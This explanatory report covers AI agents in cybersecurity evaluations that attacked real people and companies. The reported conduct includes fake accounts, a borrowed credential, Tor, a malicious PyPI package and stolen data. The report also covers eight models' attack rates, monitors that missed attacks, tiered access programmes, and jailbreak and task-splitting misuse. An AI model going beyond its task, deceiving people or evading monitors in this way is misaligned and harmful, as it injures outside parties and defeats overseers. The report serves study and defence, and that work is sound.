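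A human maintainer refused the change. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment, according to the technical report that Willison quotes. AISI found no real-world harm. It added that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because people were vigilant, and no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

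### Permissions wider than the task

AISI used the sandbox to keep the agents away from its other systems, and no agent tried to break out or attack those systems. But the sandbox was not meant to protect anyone outside AISI. Willison was surprised that AISI had set no network limits, and thought the attacks were to be expected without such limits or classifiers.

AISI allowed internet access because the agents needed to download tools and because a capable human attacker would be online. Downloading tools requires much less access than AISI granted. The second reason is stronger, because real attackers do create accounts and send emails. But the agents' goal was inside the simulated network, so attacking an uninvolved programmer could not be a legitimate way to reach it.

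Under least privilege, the agents' access might have looked like this:

| What the agents needed | Permission limited to that need | What the limit would have prevented |
|---|---|---|
| The simulated network | Connections to that network's addresses only | Contact with outside systems |
| Tools | Downloads from a store that staff filled before the run | Posts on GitHub, including messages to other agents |
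| The model's answers | One connection to the model's servers, with the credential kept outside the sandbox | Theft of the credential |
| No accounts, email or file transfers | None | Fake identities and messages to the maintainers |

A simple list of allowed download sites would probably not have stopped the attack. Many tools come from GitHub, so the list would have included it, and much of the attack took place there. Anthropic made this mistake with its Cowork proxy when it assumed that an allowed address was a safe destination.

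Blocking new accounts would have removed the fake reviewers, but an agent may not need its own account, since Sol used a borrowed credential. A store of tools that agents can read but not write to would be safer, as long as it never fetches anything new at an agent's request. Otherwise it could become a confused deputy like OpenAI's package service.

Under these limits, an agent that needs a tool nobody anticipated would have to do without it, so the test might underestimate what the model can do. Staff could add missing tools between runs.

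AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. It had judged open access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and says it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

### Hard tasks and missing instructions

According to AISI, the agents took these actions to complete their task. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the rules. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, and OpenAI's agents had also faced tasks that may have been impossible. But the difficulty of the tasks can't be the whole explanation, because some agents went beyond the task even when they had what they needed to solve it properly.

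AISI had also seen a warning sign in another test, which a configuration error had made unsolvable. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, setting off a security alert.

AISI had not told the agents how they could use the internet or that they should avoid manipulating people. It says it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. In effect, AISI relied on alignment training, a behaviour-level defence, without knowing how often it would fail under these conditions.

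An instruction would probably have helped. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the model from a summary of its work, at the point just before it submitted the malicious code. They simulated every response from the outside world, so nothing the model did reached the internet. They then inserted into the summary up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise.

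With all 16 edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack every time. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The instruction might work better in the system prompt, where developers would normally put it.

When asked directly, Mythos 5 often answered that the attack would harm a real person, but it still attacked when it resumed the same task. Developers who only ask a model about right and wrong may therefore learn little about how it will act partway through a long task.

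### Eight models in simulated tests

Järviniemi and colleagues also gave eight models 100 simulated hacking challenges, repeating each challenge several times for most models. They recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise and, when it didn't, which reason appeared most often in its reasoning.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
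|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
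| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5's is less reassuring. GPT-5.5's reasoning was mostly about obstacles, so the model might attack more often where attacking is easier.

Ordinary restrictions can stop an attack that safety training doesn't, which is a good argument for least privilege. In one run, Mythos 5 gave up on an attack because it couldn't get an email account or create a GitHub account.

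The newer Claude models may have had low rates partly because they were better at recognising tests. Their reasoning mentioned a possible alignment test much more often than Mythos 5's, which did so in only 2% of runs. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs its reasoning included a statement that its tool results were fabricated. It may have behaved differently than it would on the real internet, although its attacks still went beyond its instructions.

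All of this evidence comes from hacking exercises with the classifiers off. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, and that there is no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. It is also unsure how far the agent in the original incident understood that it was acting against real people.

### Anthropic's evaluation incidents

Anthropic had reported similar incidents five days before AISI did. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the six runs in which Claude acted against real organisations. AISI had allowed internet access deliberately, whereas Anthropic's tests had it by mistake. Irregular, the company that built Anthropic's test environments, confirms the mistake in *Addressing Recent Incidents*. In September, Anthropic added a seventh run, from a fourth incident that its first search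 had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and found a real company with the same name. It took credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of the company's data. In its reasoning, the model eventually identified the company as real in all four runs, but it continued each time.

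An internal research model broke into another company's application and stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Its decision to stop looked like progress in July but may have been luck, because the model usually continued the attack when Anthropic later reran it from earlier points in the transcript.

Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software comes, and 15 real systems installed it in about an hour. One was a security company's scanner with access to credentials, which the model stole and used to get into the company's database. The member of the public who opened the malicious code from AISI's test did so in an environment built to contain such code, and AISI knows of no comparable harm.

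Mythos 5 had noted in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computer's clock showed 2026, which was correct. Järviniemi and colleagues found the same mistake in 12% of Mythos 5's answers when they asked it whether the maintainer in AISI's incident was real.

In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had "arguably reasonably" taken real systems for simulated ones. By September, it instead attributed the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness, and said it shouldn't have drawn such strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from what Claude wrote. Anthropic still thinks that properly isolating the tests would have prevented the incidents. The two explanations are compatible, since the models behaved badly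 and the open connection let them harm real organisations.

### Monitoring built for the evaluation

AISI discovered the incident because an agent sent data through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. Without those restrictions, the agent might not have needed Tor, and AISI might have taken longer to notice.

Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the unsanctioned actions had begun three days earlier, so faster detection would have helped more than a faster response. AISI's general security monitoring checked for unusual traffic, and much of the agent's GitHub activity may have looked ordinary. A monitor given the rules of the exercise could have flagged the first fake account.

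AISI promised to add monitoring that can flag or block such actions during a run. It also promised to tighten network controls, require staff to justify any internet access, and check that agents can solve each task by the intended route. It paused its riskiest hacking tests in the meantime. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that the institute had made these changes and could resume most of its testing.

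Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets similar rules for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards. By default, the only outside connection allowed is to the model itself. Testers must also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet". Anthropic's earlier prompts had falsely described the environment as offline, which gave Claude a reason to treat real systems as part of the simulation.

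Monitors can make mistakes too. Anthropic tested several on its own incidents. In those tests, its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour. But monitors that review a model's written reasoning after it acts missed the PyPI attack, because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic built these monitors after the incidents, so even the good results are weak evidence of how well they would catch new attacks.

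A network block doesn't depend on the model's reasoning, but someone has to set it up correctly, so Anthropic now asks its partners to verify the network settings before every evaluation.

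## Restricting who can use a model's dangerous capabilities

After the July incidents, AISI and Anthropic tightened the limits on what agents could reach. A developer can also limit who can use a model's most dangerous capabilities. Anthropic does this by offering one model in two forms. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, but only customers Anthropic has approved can use Claude Mythos 5.2, which has some cybersecurity and biology safeguards relaxed.

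### One model in two forms

Fable's classifiers block most biology research, the writing of exploits (programs that use a software flaw), and penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). Pogorelec reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and Anthropic considers the safeguards just as robust. The safeguards seem to reduce performance only slightly outside the restricted subjects. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos, and attributes such gaps to tasks where the safeguards intervened.

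Fable and Mythos are two forms of the same model, so anyone who gets past Fable's classifiers gets much of what Mythos would have given them. Even if the software that checks whether an account has approval works perfectly, Anthropic still relies on a behaviour-level defence against everyone without approval.

Keeping the strongest model away from the public altogether would be safer. Anthropic did this in spring 2026, when it offered Claude Mythos Preview only to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that secure critical software. Anthropic wrote at the time that it had not yet built strong enough safeguards against misuse of the model's hacking abilities, and that it knew of no other developer that had. It released Fable 5 soon afterwards.

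### The same request from a defender and an attacker

Suppose two people paste the same public description of a software flaw into a chatbot, and each asks for a program that proves the flaw is exploitable. One wants to know whether her company's servers are at risk, and the other wants to break into someone else's. If a filter sees only the text x, it must treat them alike:

$$P(\text{block} \mid x,\ \text{attacker}) = P(\text{block} \mid x,\ \text{defender})$$

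Even a better filter can't tell attackers from defenders when both send the same text. If it blocks 99% of the attackers, it also blocks 99% of the defenders. Asking people about their purpose doesn't help much, because an attacker can lie.

Checking who the person is adds information that the text doesn't contain. Suppose 1% of the people who send this request are attackers, and that an identity check approves 90% of the defenders and 2% of the attackers. The share of attackers among the approved users is then

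$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.02}{0.01 \times 0.02 + 0.99 \times 0.90} \approx 0.02\%$$

or about one in 4,500, down from one in 100. These error rates are invented, but any real check will have some, so it can't guarantee that every approved user is honest. The software that applies the decision can offer a narrower guarantee. If it works correctly, an account without approval can't reach Mythos by rewording its request.

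### What Anthropic checks and what it unlocks

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the safeguards on the company's public models "block most cyber work", and that defenders therefore need another route. Since October the programme has had three tiers.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Organisations and individuals | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming that a reported flaw is real | No default limit | Two days |
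| Red Team | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids and flight systems | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | 25 | None |

Every tier includes Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, individuals must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number.

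The Red Team tier requires more. A company's own testing team needs proof of a security programme, such as a current certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. It must also show that its testers are qualified or experienced, and confirm that someone with authority over each system approves every test in advance. A classifier can't tell from the text of a request whether a test is authorised. The company's confirmation supplies that information, although Anthropic has to take the company's word for individual tests. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that Anthropic vets members of the top tier together with the US government.

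The programme partly follows the principle of least privilege. Approval for security work doesn't relax the biology safeguards, so biologists have to apply to a separate programme. Anthropic had acknowledged in August that Fable wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic advises managers at approved companies to give the higher tiers only to people whose work needs them. Extortion, mass destruction of data and several other activities remain forbidden in every tier.

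Software enforces some of the conditions for extra access. If a company exceeds its user limit in Anthropic's developer console, all its workspaces lose the extra access until it is back within the limit. But the company only has to attest that it does background checks and controls its outgoing network connections, so a careless or dishonest applicant could claim to do more than it does.

Anthropic also offers some of Mythos's abilities without this vetting. Customers on its Enterprise plan can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and tracks whether anyone has fixed them. The product limits what customers can do with the model, so vetting them matters less.

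### OpenAI's trusted-access programme

OpenAI describes its own programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, as a framework based on identity and trust. With GPT-5.5 it offered three levels of access, according to The Decoder. The public got the model with standard restrictions, and approved defenders got it with relaxed filters. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a variant for authorised penetration testing, had the fewest restrictions and was at first available only to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure.

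In OpenAI's example of the public level, a user asks for a working exploit for a known flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The service either flags the chat and directs the user to the programme, or declines and offers defensive help, such as a scanner that finds vulnerable versions of React.

Anthropic mainly adjusts the safeguards around one model, whereas OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber to be more permissive. This may make little difference to an approved user, because both companies set permissions by account. Both also worry about stolen accounts. IT Brief New Zealand reports that individuals who use OpenAI's most cyber-capable models must turn on Advanced Account Security, while organisations can instead attest that their logins resist phishing.

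OpenAI barred approved customers from extending their access to their own customers. Anthropic lets its approved customers use the model in some services for clients after a separate review, provided the clients never prompt the model or see its raw output. OpenAI's later programme, Daybreak Trusted Access, has Blue and Red tiers and limits use to systems that the user owns, operates or has explicit permission to test.

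### Counting flags by account

The provider checks a user's identity at the start, then monitors the account for as long as it is in use. It records how often the classifiers flag each account and looks for signs that several accounts belong to one person, such as shared payment details or very similar prompts. It can then investigate or ban the accounts.

Suppose an attacker needs 100,000 flagged attempts to find a working jailbreak, and the provider suspends any account that collects 50 flags in a month. The UK AI Security Institute's automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers took more than 100,000 queries and triggered many flags.

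An honest user who has 1,000 exchanges a month, with false flags on 0.05% of them, collects one flag every two months on average. A security engineer whose work triggers false flags 20 times as often collects ten a month. If those flags are independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the engineer's chance of reaching the limit in a given month is

$$\sum_{k=50}^{\infty} \frac{e^{-10}\,10^k}{k!} \approx 2 \times 10^{-19}$$

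The attacker reaches the limit after 50 attempts, which is 0.05% of the number needed. With one account, an attacker who stayed just below the limit, at 49 flags a month, would need about 170 years. To finish within a month, the attacker would need 2,000 accounts and would lose them all. If the provider could link the accounts in groups of 20 and apply the limit to each group, the attacker would need 40,000 accounts.

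In practice, a coding agent that keeps retrying a blocked command overnight might collect 50 flags because of one misunderstanding, so a person should review the account before the provider bans it. Verification can make this review easier. An honest engineer who has moved to a tier that allows her work should trigger far fewer flags, so a long run of them on an unverified account becomes more suspicious.

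Limiting how many times a user can be flagged does little to stop an attacker who needs few attempts. Someone who buys a working jailbreak, or splits a forbidden task into permitted parts, may never trigger a flag.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

A provider that monitors accounts may stop an attack only after the hackers have broken into some of their targets, as happened in the best-known case. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had detected a hacking campaign in mid-September, and said with high confidence that the Chinese state had sponsored it. The hackers used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in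 each campaign.

The hackers told Claude they worked for a legitimate cybersecurity company and were doing defensive testing. They split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless out of context. A filter that judged each exchange separately would have had trouble telling these requests from a real tester's. Sustained activity against 30 organisations is much harder to explain as authorised work, but a provider can detect it only by looking across exchanges.

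Anthropic investigated for about ten days, banned accounts as it identified them, and notified affected organisations and the authorities. Its monitoring cut the campaign short, but some of the break-ins had already succeeded. We can't infer from one detected campaign how many others went undetected.

Security researchers criticised the report for leaving out indicators of compromise, the technical traces that other organisations need to check whether the same group has attacked them. Kevin Beaumont, one of the critics, thought existing detection methods would probably work against the attack because it relied on open-source tools. Others doubted the claim of 80–90% autonomy, which Anthropic hadn't explained in enough detail for anyone to verify. Anthropic also corrected the figure in its announcement from thousands of requests per second to thousands in total, often several per second.

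The claim that spies used Claude is fairly credible, because reporting it is embarrassing for Anthropic. The autonomy figure deserves more doubt, since it also advertises what Claude can do. Anthropic itself reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented login details that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its results.

### False identities, stolen accounts and other providers

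Under the current rules, a group posing as a security company to get Red Team access would need documents to support its claim. A small testing firm without an accreditation or similar proof can qualify with a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a redacted contract, report or client reference from the past year. Verification would probably stop many criminals, but a patient government intelligence service could probably arrange everything required.

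Breaking into an approved company might be easier. In June 2026, attackers got malware onto a Binance engineer's computer, before the October theft from the company. An intruder who did the same at a Red Team member could use its access to Mythos, with requests that would resemble the company's normal work.

Anthropic tries to limit this risk by restricting API keys, the codes that let software use an account. In its developer console, the two higher tiers don't allow these keys. Until 15 December 2026, the Defense tier accepts keys that expire within seven days. A short expiry makes a key less useful to a thief who finds it in old code, but it doesn't protect the account if the thief controls a logged-in user's computer.

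Each provider can monitor only its own accounts. A banned attacker can move to another provider, or divide a task between several, much as Jones and colleagues divided theirs between two models. If providers shared their flags, they could detect more of these attacks, but an honest user wrongly flagged by one provider might then lose access to all of them.

### Privacy and unequal access

According to LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026), approved users accept closer monitoring in exchange for fewer filters. By default, Anthropic keeps their data and has people review automated safety flags. This is a drawback for security teams, whose prompts may describe unfixed flaws in their own products. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warned customers that safety monitoring and "potential government visibility" had become closely related.

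Exempting some organisations from data retention protects their secrets, but if an intruder takes over one of their accounts, Anthropic has no stored prompts to search for patterns of misuse.

Monitoring also affects people who never applied for special access. According to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), a policy that took effect in July 2026 allows Anthropic to ask some users with flagged accounts for a passport or driving licence, a selfie and a template of their facial geometry. The company says this applies only to a small group and lets them appeal instead of losing their accounts. An honest user whom a classifier flagged by mistake might still not want to hand over a face scan.

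Small defenders have the most trouble qualifying for the higher tiers. A large bank can easily produce a security certificate and a list of testers. But a consultant who works alone testing a local hospital's network can't apply for Red Team access as an individual, and a new business can't qualify without an accreditation or similar proof. The consultant can use the Defense tier, but it doesn't cover penetration testing. Red Team reviews also take longer than the planned two weeks because of high demand.

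Governments can make access even more unequal. Stan (2026) reported in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* that about 100 security leaders called for a reversal after the US government restricted Fable 5 in June. They argued that the ban took a tool away from defenders while the Chinese company Zhipu AI filled the gap with GLM-5.2. Later that month, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to selected organisations, according to Moon (2026) in *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*. These were US organisations, so defenders elsewhere had to wait.

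A model's developer can help small defenders by running the model for them. Anthropic (2026) now offers open-source projects regular free scans by its strongest models. Maintainers get a list of flaws without having to qualify for direct access, but they must still find time to check and fix them.

### Models that anyone can download

Access control doesn't work for open-weight models, which people can download and run without an account that the provider could monitor or ban. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best restricted ones, so restricting a model mostly delays attackers. In cybersecurity, this delay helps if defenders fix flaws before attackers get similar tools.

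Glasswing's partners reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, and Anthropic found 5,500 more in open-source software by October. More than 33,000 of these have so far been rated critical or high severity, Claims Journal reports. However, Anthropic concedes that this has not yet reduced the risk enough.

How many flaws defenders fix matters more than how many they find. For example, if they fixed half of the remaining flaws every three months, a six-month lead would leave a quarter open when downloadable models caught up. If fixing half took six months instead, half would still be open.

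An open-weight model can also be dangerous without matching Mythos. In a test on 1,829 published vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6%, Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off found 81.3%, and Mythos 5.1 found 78.3%. A model somewhat weaker than the best may therefore find most of the same flaws. Because these flaws were already public, the scores are weaker evidence of how well models find unreported ones.

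A delay probably helps less in biology. A company can fix a software flaw with an update, but protecting people against a new pathogen may take a vaccine and a long campaign to distribute it. Restricting a biological tool also achieves less if someone can have an AI agent build a replacement. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested whether coding agents can rebuild restricted biological tools. Where they can, developers need to control what their coding agents will build as well as who can use the original tool. That is a much larger job, because coding agents have many more users than specialised biological tools.
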